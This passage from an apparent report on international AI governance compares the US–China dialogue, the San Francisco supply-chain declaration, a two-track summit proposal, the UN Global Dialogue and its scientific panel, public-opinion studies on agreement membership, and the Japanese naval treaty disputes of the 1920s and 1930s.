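The smallest group that includes both leading AI powers is the United States and China themselves, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for dealing with incidents. These arrangements do not require either government to restrain its developers, but they can reduce misunderstanding. For example, if an AI system in one country accidentally caused damage in the other, officials could use the channel to explain this before the other side treated it as an attack.

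Governments often accept an exchange of information more readily than a limit, as the signatories of the 1936 naval treaty did. A US–China channel is less demanding than the advance notices that treaty required, because it deals with events after they happen. Still, the two rivals agreed to it, and neither could have obtained it by meeting only with friendly governments.

The American and Chinese presidents were due to meet on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. China also announced a three-way meeting there with Russia. American officials had said its subjects would include nuclear arms control and Iran.

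### The supply-chain pact and China's objection

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reported in June that Pax Silica had 24 member countries, more than twice the declaration's ten initial signatories.

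The signatories wrote of economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers without naming China. The Jiji Press report *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the declaration as drafted with China in mind and timed to send a message before the presidents met.

The pact covers many areas, including software, raw materials, manufacturing equipment, ports, energy systems and digital platforms, but requires little of its signatories. They proposed five working groups but adopted no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or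 the department had spent.

| Text | Parties | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Deadline? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, Oct 2023 | 7 states and the EU | No | No | No | Partly, through developers' own reports |
| G7 chair's statement, Oct 2026 | Issued by France after a meeting of 7 states and the EU | No | No | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, Nov 2026 | 10 states | No | No | None reported | None reported |

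China objected to the pact the day after it was signed. Asked about it, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not be "forming exclusive groupings" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She would not say whether China would raise the matter with the American president. In *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) argued that a few states should not be able to decide who has the right to take part in AI governance. 张 also predicted that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and slow innovation.

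The complaint that the pact excludes China is accurate, and China can point to its own proposed AI organisation, whose founding agreement AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported in July. But excluding China is the pact's purpose. Partners who want to depend less on Chinese minerals do not need China's consent, whereas a joint limit on frontier models would be hard to sustain without it. The argument against exclusive groups is therefore stronger for rules on AI development than for supply agreements.

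Other absences matter more for the pact's own aims. The ten signatories did not include Taiwan, which has major chip factories, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines chipmakers need. 观察者网 relayed a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that the American proposals were too broad and could reduce Europe's control over its own rules. Vague terms may make it easier to attract such governments. If so, the signatories are already making the usual trade of a weaker agreement for a wider membership, with only ten members so far.

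### The two-track proposal

The last design tries to combine a small negotiating group with a large meeting. Velasco and colleagues proposed it shortly before the Paris summit, when the guest list was growing from about 30 countries to more than 90. They thought a universal meeting would struggle to reach decisions, while a selective one would draw criticism as "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world", so they recommended dividing the summit into two tracks.

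| | Core track | Wider track |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Uses of AI in the public interest |
| Countries | Those that meet agreed criteria | Guests of the host, or countries proposed by a core-track committee |
| Who sets the agenda | The core countries | The host |
| Role in choosing hosts | Members vote and may bid | None |
| Expected results | Political declarations | Other projects and announcements |

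The suggested criteria for the core are a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, and the rules it has adopted or is developing. Members would review the criteria periodically, so a country left out at first could qualify later. Velasco and colleagues name sixteen likely participants: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

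All sixteen had been at Bletchley. They are the members of Sunak's inner group plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. China is the most important addition, because including it would bring the two main AI powers into the same negotiations between governments. Velasco and colleagues also warned that relying heavily on the network of national safety institutes, which did not include China, could discourage China from taking part.

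The proposal's criteria do not fully determine its list of sixteen members. Very few of these members have authority over a frontier AI company, so most must qualify through their experts or regulations, for which the proposal sets no minimum. The EU and five of its member states would hold six of the sixteen places. No African or Latin American country is on the list, although Kenya belonged to the network of safety institutes and Brazil had attended the Bletchley summit.

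Countries outside the core would have no say over the rules for advanced AI, because they would not choose the core's agenda or negotiate its declarations. A committee of core members could help decide which of them to invite. The proposal recommends rotating the summit between regions, but only core countries could bid to host it. With the likely membership, it would never go to Africa or Latin America. Switzerland, the 2027 host, is not among the sixteen and would also have been ineligible.

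Velasco and colleagues accept that the summits may lose some legitimacy by having a selective core. They reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI questions, and that the summits should not duplicate those institutions. They also recommend regular contact with the United Nations, which would keep other countries better informed but would not give them a vote.

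How much this exclusion matters depends on what the core decides. If sixteen participants agreed to restrain only their own developers, the rest would carry no new obligations, much as Belgium lost nothing when five other powers limited their battleships. But rules about which countries may buy advanced models or chips would mainly burden governments that had never consented. Even a limit on developers could affect outsiders if it was too weak, since a dangerous model could do harm far beyond the country that built it.

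China had more power at the wider of Washington's two tables than guests would have in the proposal's wider track. China could refuse to consent to a treaty, whereas guests would be discussing public benefits and would have nothing comparable to refuse. Governments would, however, know the criteria for a seat in advance, which is an improvement on Washington.

Sixteen participants might still fail to agree, because the core would include both the United States and China, and a single rule would again have to satisfy the more reluctant of the two. It might help if countries with frontier developers accepted duties that the others do not need. Velasco and colleagues concentrate on who attends, hosts and sets the agenda, and leave open what each member's obligations would be.

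## United Nations efforts: universal membership

The countries outside the proposed core track already have an equal vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which has 193 members. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but those on subjects such as AI are not legally binding. It can also set up UN bodies, and in 2025 it created two for AI.

### An American resolution and a Chinese one

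The United States introduced the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that the total later rose to 123, including China. The American delegate said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

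The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July, with over 140 sponsors and American support. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Both resolutions exclude military AI and begin with the same promise to close the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not.

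China and the United States could support each other's resolutions because neither had to change its conduct. The Chinese text calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI did not fit that description, but the United States could accept the phrase without withdrawing the rule. The firmest clause in the American text calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but it names no such systems and sets no deadline.

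### How the plans for a dialogue changed

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reported that Costa Rica and Spain would lead the talks on how the panel and dialogue would work.

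Those talks produced Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Consensus means that no government asked for a vote, so governments can join one despite considerable reluctance. Successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) show how much the plans changed.

| Version | Planned result of the first two Dialogues |
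|---|---|
| Second revision, June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in a review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The United Nations draft of 24 June was the most ambitious, although even that would have led only to another non-binding resolution. The draft of 17 July still provided for negotiations. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors, sent it to governments as the final draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so at least one government probably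 objected, but the drafts do not show which one.

Negotiators weakened some provisions but strengthened the one on conflicts of interest. The second revision let candidates for the panel choose whether to disclose such conflicts, while the adopted resolution requires them to do so.

### Choosing the forty experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an early plan for a 20-member committee to choose them, with governments electing half of the committee. The final rules, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), instead required the secretary-general, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend a list balanced by region and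 gender, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The Assembly would then appoint the members.

Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* reported that his list included two people from the United States, the most allowed for any country.

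The United States nevertheless asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 and voted against the appointments, joined only by Paraguay. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, which leaves 72 members that did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, regretted that a vote had been held.

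American diplomats objected to the panel itself more than to the people on it. They argued that it went beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The article also reported that Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The American objection is hard to reconcile with the same administration's decision the previous August to let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus. The panel also has little power to misuse, since it can only assess existing research, and its reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it.

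At the Washington Naval Conference in 1921, a power could usually stop a proposal by refusing its consent. In the UN General Assembly, the United States, the leading AI power, objected to the appointment of experts and lost by 115 votes. The majority could overrule it because the appointments placed no obligation on the United States, but it could not have made American companies accept a limit on their models.

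### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts 163 national delegations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. By either count of states, far more governments took part than had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier.

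The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The scientific panel's first report, which its members presented at the meeting, helps explain the governments' ranking. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most of the governments in Geneva therefore had no frontier developers to restrain but good reason to want better access. The panel also warned that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because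 they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

At the February vote, the Group of 77 had made its main demand, for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The EU wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who promoted economic growth and the wide adoption of AI. She also wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

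Speakers differed on whether to mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, and that the statements of Japan and Türkiye did not refer to human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay said that AI should have a basis in international human rights law. The division was not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan left out human rights and Uruguay included them.

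Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the February vote, and its own statement in July went further than its bloc's. This may be because a joint text has to suit its least willing member, or because the bloc preferred to use its time on development. Leaving out human rights does not necessarily mean rejecting them. Both of the 2024 resolutions affirm human rights, and no government had asked for a vote on either.

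Access to AI was easier to agree on. EJIL: Talk! identifies it as the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's existing work on development. By contrast, the national statements offered few ideas about where governments could deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

Protecting children also had wide support. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially that of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on the safety of minors online. Forums of seven and of more than 160 members thus took much the same position on a subject where nearly all governments want similar things.

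### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's main written result is an 18-page summary published on 8 September 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, wrote it as co-chairs, so it records their view of the discussion and does not commit the governments that took part. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

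- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

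None of these areas concerns a specific severe risk, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or humans losing control of AI, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

| Text | Approved by | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Deadline? | Can others check? |
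|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | General Assembly | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | General Assembly | No | No | Only for a UN report | No |
| Co-chairs' summary, September 2026 | The two co-chairs | No | No | No | No |

The numbers and dates in Resolution 79/325 apply to the size of the panel and the timing of the meetings, not to anyone's use of AI.

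A group of civil society coalitions had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the prohibitions they wanted in the co-chairs' summary, which covered mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. These prohibitions would not have been binding, but they would have given governments something definite to accept or reject.

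### Too many states or too small a mandate

Under Resolution 79/325, the Geneva Dialogue is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and its co-chairs draft a summary. Nobody asked the more than 160 governments to agree on strong terms, so the weak summary is poor evidence that they cannot. The Dialogue did what its mandate required, whereas the World Disarmament Conference set out to limit arms and failed.

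However, the same large membership wrote that mandate. Members may have dropped the negotiated declaration because they needed to satisfy 193 governments. One or two powerful governments may instead have insisted on the change, in which case a much smaller meeting that included them could have ended the same way. The published drafts are consistent with both explanations.

Other treaties show more clearly whether a large membership alone prevents strict terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and passes all four tests. It is legally binding, bans an entire class of weapons, gave countries that possessed them ten years to destroy their stocks, and sends international inspectors to military sites and chemical plants. Russia and the United States both finished years late, but under inspection. About 40 states drafted the convention at the Conference on Disarmament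 in Geneva before the General Assembly endorsed it and other countries joined. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks, had already agreed with each other to make deep cuts. The convention therefore shows that a nearly universal agreement can be strict, but not that nearly 200 governments could write a strict one together. The drafting also took over a decade, which would be a serious drawback for AI.

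### The case for a universal forum

Defenders of the Dialogue mostly argue that it gives a voice to governments that other forums leave out. The United Nations describes it as the first time every country has had "a seat at the table" on AI. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents it as a response to growing inequalities of power between governments, and between industry and everyone else. The paper describes the choice of co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia as an attempt to move the centre of discussion away from the usual Western countries.

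The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a research centre at New York University, makes the case with more reservations. It argues that the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, with companies and civil society also present. But it accepts that this makes agreement harder, and that the main challenge is to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. It is a separate question whether universal membership makes other countries more willing to accept a forum's rules.

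According to IT-Online, Tammsaar said before the meeting that it should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", referring to the 1945 conference where fifty countries completed and signed the UN Charter. That conference produced a binding treaty with wide membership, but unlike the Dialogue, it started from a draft that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had written the year before.

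People at a private forum that Tanner and colleagues helped run were cautiously positive about Geneva. Several thought it was the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

### Calls for a convention

In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Erdoğan of Türkiye made the most direct request for a treaty. He said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected his speech and others in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

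| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape |
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but not if a few countries or companies then control access |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and strategy |
| Nigeria | Rejects an approach based mainly on fear of AI |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm |

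Uniform terms that suited all six would be difficult to write. A convention would at least be legally binding, but in his call for one, Erdoğan did not specify what it would limit, by when, or how anyone would check compliance.

The United States would be an even greater obstacle. At a Security Council meeting on AI that month, Michael Kratsios warned that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance". The General Assembly could adopt a convention over American objections, but it could not make the United States join. A treaty without the United States would leave out three-quarters of the computing power that the scientific panel had counted, so it could do little to restrain the development of frontier models.

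One alternative is to keep membership broad but limit the subject. At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Most governments have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, so many would find this ban easy to accept, but it would change little unless it also required them to control what companies and individuals can do with AI. Amodei also proposed evaluation and verification systems, which matter here because the 1972 treaty has no inspectors.

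Finland and Norway instead began with willing governments. On 21 September, they launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, with the support of 22 leaders. They also wanted governments to explore creating an international institution. This approach is closer to starting small and adding members later, although the appeal does not bind the leaders who sign it.

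### New York, May 2027

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. This is a harder task than their predecessors had, because common understandings require governments to agree, while a co-chairs' summary needs no one else's approval.

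The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Resolution 79/325 does not require the common understandings to be binding or to contain limits, so even a successful meeting could produce a text that fails all four tests. The scientific panel's members will serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has no firm mandate beyond the New York session. The Assembly can decide at the September review whether to continue it.

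## Whether wide membership brings legitimacy

Defenders of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI value it mainly because every government can take part, but a forum can also earn acceptance through its results. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished these two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect the wishes of the people they affect, and output legitimacy from decisions that serve those people well. Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely mostly on output, because Europeans lacked the strong common identity that persuades an outvoted minority to accept a majority's decision. The common identity among the UN's 193 member states is even weaker.

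In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished an institution's right to rule from people's belief that it has that right. Whether people accept an institution depends on what they believe, but the paper's tests for the right itself suggest what they might reasonably look for. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and avoid serious violations of human rights. It should also provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, live up to its own procedures and goals, and disclose enough for outsiders to judge it.

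Buchanan and Keohane did not think the consent of states was enough for legitimacy. Many governments do not represent their people, and a weak state may consent because it has no better option. China, for example, accepted the Shandong settlement in 1922 under pressure from Britain and the United States. A long list of signatories can therefore include governments that think the terms unfair. A universal forum might also fail the test of benefit if it publishes only summaries when a smaller group could achieve more.

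### Whose acceptance a forum needs

Governments bound by a rule can break it or withdraw, while those left out can build what the rule forbids or set up their own forum. Voters, legislators and armed forces can also turn against an agreement their own government has signed.

How much each group matters depends on the rule. For example, rules about who may buy AI chips would need the cooperation of countries that could resell the chips, even if those countries build no frontier models.

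A forum can lose the support of one group by winning over another. Falkner (2015) examined the case for climate clubs, small groups of countries that cooperate on climate change outside the full UN negotiations. One argument for them is that they could reconcile the unequal power of states with the needs of a global agreement. Giving powerful governments a larger say may make them more willing to accept a forum and weaker governments less willing. Equal votes in the UN General Assembly had the opposite effect in February 2026, when the majority appointed the AI panel over American objections.

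Researchers often assume that a club becomes more legitimate as it grows. According to RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam, growth makes climate clubs more representative, but they must be "exclusive enough to be ambitious and inclusive enough to be legitimate" (RIFS, 2026). Survey experiments can test part of this assumption by measuring whether ordinary people prefer agreements with more members.

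### What the public prefers

Most of these studies are conjoint experiments, in which researchers show each person pairs of imaginary agreements and ask which is better. The researchers vary the agreements' features at random, so they can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an agreement.

Climate policy is the best-studied case. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) varied the number of countries taking part, and *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer) did the same in the two countries with the largest emissions. *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (Gampfer, 2016) tested support for climate clubs as an alternative to the nearly universal UN climate convention. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and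 van Lieshout, 2022) used a simpler experiment, asking about a carbon tax that a country would introduce either alone or alongside other major economies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on AI rules.

| Study | People surveyed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechtel and Scheve | 8,500 in France, Germany, Britain and the United States | 20, 80 or 160 member countries | Compared with 20 members, support is 9 percentage points higher for 80 and 15 points higher for 160 |
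| Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer | 3,000 in China and 3,007 in the United States | Different numbers of members, up to 190 | Support rises with the number of members in both countries |
| Gampfer | National samples in the United States and India | Climate clubs with different designs | Low support for clubs as such, but some designs raise it |
| Bechtel and colleagues | 6,000 in France, Germany and Britain | A carbon tax introduced alone or with other major economies | 53% approve if alone, 59% if with others |
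| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 in seven countries | National or international AI rules | International rules are ahead by about 3 points |

People in the climate studies generally preferred wider agreements, but they also cared about cost. In Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, raising the cost of an agreement from 0.5% to 1% of national income reduced support by 10 points, enough to cancel the gain from expanding the membership from 20 countries to 80. A government that accepted a much more expensive agreement in order to include more countries might therefore lose public support overall.

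The results also suggest that people like wide membership partly because they expect it to work. Among respondents who strongly favoured climate cooperation, an agreement with 160 countries drew 20 points more support than one with 20 countries, compared with about 9 points more among those who favoured cooperation least. The number of members mattered more to people who had matched another player's generosity in a gift-card game. They may have thought it unfair for their own country to make sacrifices while others did not. Neither motive is quite the same as believing that every country deserves a voice.

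Bechtel and colleagues tested the importance of results more directly. They told some respondents that experts expected the carbon tax to prevent most of the damage from climate change, and others that it would prevent only a little. Among those given the optimistic forecast, approval rose from 57% to 62% when other countries took part. Among those given the pessimistic one, it barely changed. So a forum's wide membership may win it little support if people expect its agreements to achieve little. But expected results cannot explain the whole effect, because other countries' participation raised approval even when everyone heard the same optimistic forecast.

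The most relevant evidence on having a voice comes from Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, who found that people preferred agreements whose details the countries had decided jointly. Americans were particularly keen to include China, and became more so when the researchers told them that its coal use had risen. They seem to have thought that a large polluter was the country an agreement most needed, whereas Liz Truss argued before the Bletchley summit that China should be left out because it was untrustworthy.

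Gampfer found that a club could gain support by offering benefits only to its members and penalising countries outside. These measures might make the club more popular in member countries but less acceptable in the countries it excludes and penalises.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people cared much more about the aim of AI rules than about whether the rules were national or international. The preference for rules that protect safety over rules that promote innovation was 12 points, about four times the preference for international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The American and Chinese governments matter most to a limit on frontier AI, and their publics therefore seem to be putting little pressure on them to negotiate one. The experiment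 did not specify how many countries would write the international rules, so its results could support rules written by the G7 as easily as rules written by the UN.

These studies are weaker evidence about how governments behave. A respondent can choose an agreement with 160 members without having to persuade any of them to join. Governments also worry about falling behind a rival, which matters more for warships and AI than for carbon taxes. The smallest agreement in Bechtel and Scheve's experiment had 20 members, four times as many as the Washington naval treaty. The four countries they surveyed were rich democracies that are usually included in important negotiations. People in countries that are usually left out might care much more about who takes part.

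### Japan's seat and Japan's grievance

Japan took part in the Washington naval talks, and its government signed the treaties of 1922 and 1930, but many of its naval officers never accepted them.

The officers' objection to the 60% ratio began with Japanese planners' assumption that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's if Japan had 70% of American strength, and 67% larger if it had 60%. The officers therefore believed that Japan could win a war at the 70% ratio but would lose one at 60%.

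Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and chief delegate at Washington, accepted 60% anyway. In a message he dictated for Tokyo, he argued that Japan could not afford a war with the United States, because only America could lend it enough money to fight one. His naval adviser, Kanji Kato, who was not related to him, bitterly opposed the ratio. Tomosaburo Kato had enough authority to overrule him, but he died in 1923, and the treaty lost its strongest defender in the navy.

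The London treaty of 1930 turned this naval dispute into a constitutional one. The Japanese navy was unhappy with its quota for heavy cruisers, and it had wanted 78,000 tons of submarines, about 50% more than it received. On 1 April, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi's cabinet told its delegates to accept. Kanji Kato, by then chief of the naval general staff, took his objections to the emperor the next day.

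Japan's constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces in Article 11 and the power to decide their peacetime size in Article 12. The general staff advised him on matters of command. Hamaguchi's government held that the cabinet could decide the size of the fleet. Critics argued that it could not do so against the staff's advice, and accused Hamaguchi of violating the emperor's right of supreme command. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, made the same charge in parliament, although such a precedent would also have weakened any government the party formed.

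Hamaguchi had won a large majority in the February election, and he got the treaty through. Kanji Kato resigned in June. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, approved this one on 1 October after months of argument. On 14 November, Tomeo Sagoya, a member of an ultranationalist group, shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. Hamaguchi died of his injuries the following August. The treaty had angered people, but so had his government's economic policy, which had deepened the effects of the Great Depression.

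The attack did not overturn the treaty, but the treaty's opponents soon gained control of the navy. In May 1932 young naval officers helped kill another prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, even though he had led the Seiyukai when it opposed the treaty. Over the next two years, the navy minister, Mineo Osumi, forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the London terms. By the time Japan gave notice in 1934, a little over a year before it walked out of the last conference, few naval leaders were left to defend the ratios.

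Adding members to the naval conferences would not have removed Japanese nationalists' grievance over the unequal quotas, which gave them a simple number to resent. Kanji Kato objected to Japan's place in the ranking, and he would have objected just as much if fifty countries had approved it. Such resentment is a drawback of setting different terms for different states, and a model of how much each state will cut does not include it.

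Japan's seat still had some value. It helped the government obtain the delay in American cruiser building, and it gave Hamaguchi something to defend. The treaties lasted until 1936, and might not have if the other powers had simply announced a limit for Japan. Soviet Russia, which had no seat at Washington, had rejected the conference's decisions before it opened. Participation seems to have won the Japanese government's consent for a time, but it could not make the navy or the wider public regard the result as fair.

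### The countries left out of AI forums

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN secretary-general's High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them, and only seven countries were party to all seven.

The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Including a G7 statement meant that no more than seven countries could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, although it leaves out UNESCO's recommendation, which nearly every country adopted. It is also out of date as a description of AI forums generally, since New Delhi and the G7's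 Friends Group have both attracted many more governments.

The count measures participation, not acceptance. Some of the 118 governments may have had no interest in a meeting about frontier models, and others may have resented being left out. China has complained about exclusive groups more forcefully than most of the 118, but it is not among them because it was party to two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

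Before the Bletchley summit, Adan set out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* why rich countries might prefer to meet alone. A small group can agree faster, and the few countries whose companies build the most advanced AI could remove much of the danger by themselves. Their rules might also spread later, as the OECD's plan for a minimum corporate tax spread to more than 130 countries.

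She thought these arguments had merit but were based on too low an estimate of how quickly AI spreads. As AI becomes cheaper to build, more countries will be able to make systems that only a few can make today. Some risks already depend on the least careful country. If one government allows someone to publish an AI tool that helps design biological weapons, people anywhere could use it. Such tools need fairly little computing power, so countries without a frontier developer might already have enough.

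Her reply is strong for rules about misuse and weaker for limits on the largest models. A country with no frontier developer cannot break a limit on frontier development, at least until the technology spreads or a developer moves there. For rules on biological design tools, almost every country would eventually have to take part. Negotiators can write the first draft without every country present, but the countries they leave out could be harder to persuade later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the same concern about governments that form clubs with their allies.

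Adan cites two failed agreements as warnings: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, concluded in 2010. Rich countries led both, and she argues that the countries left out came to distrust them. But opposition within the participating countries did more to end them. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after large protests in Europe. These cases are better evidence that a small, secretive negotiation can lose public support in the countries taking part.

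Poorer countries can also contribute knowledge that rich ones lack. Many of the workers who collect and label data for AI systems live there, and their governments have dealt with problems that are less common elsewhere. Adan also argues that it is unfair to give most of the world no say, because AI systems built in a few countries affect jobs, politics and safety everywhere. This moral argument would hold even if inclusion did not make the rules more effective.

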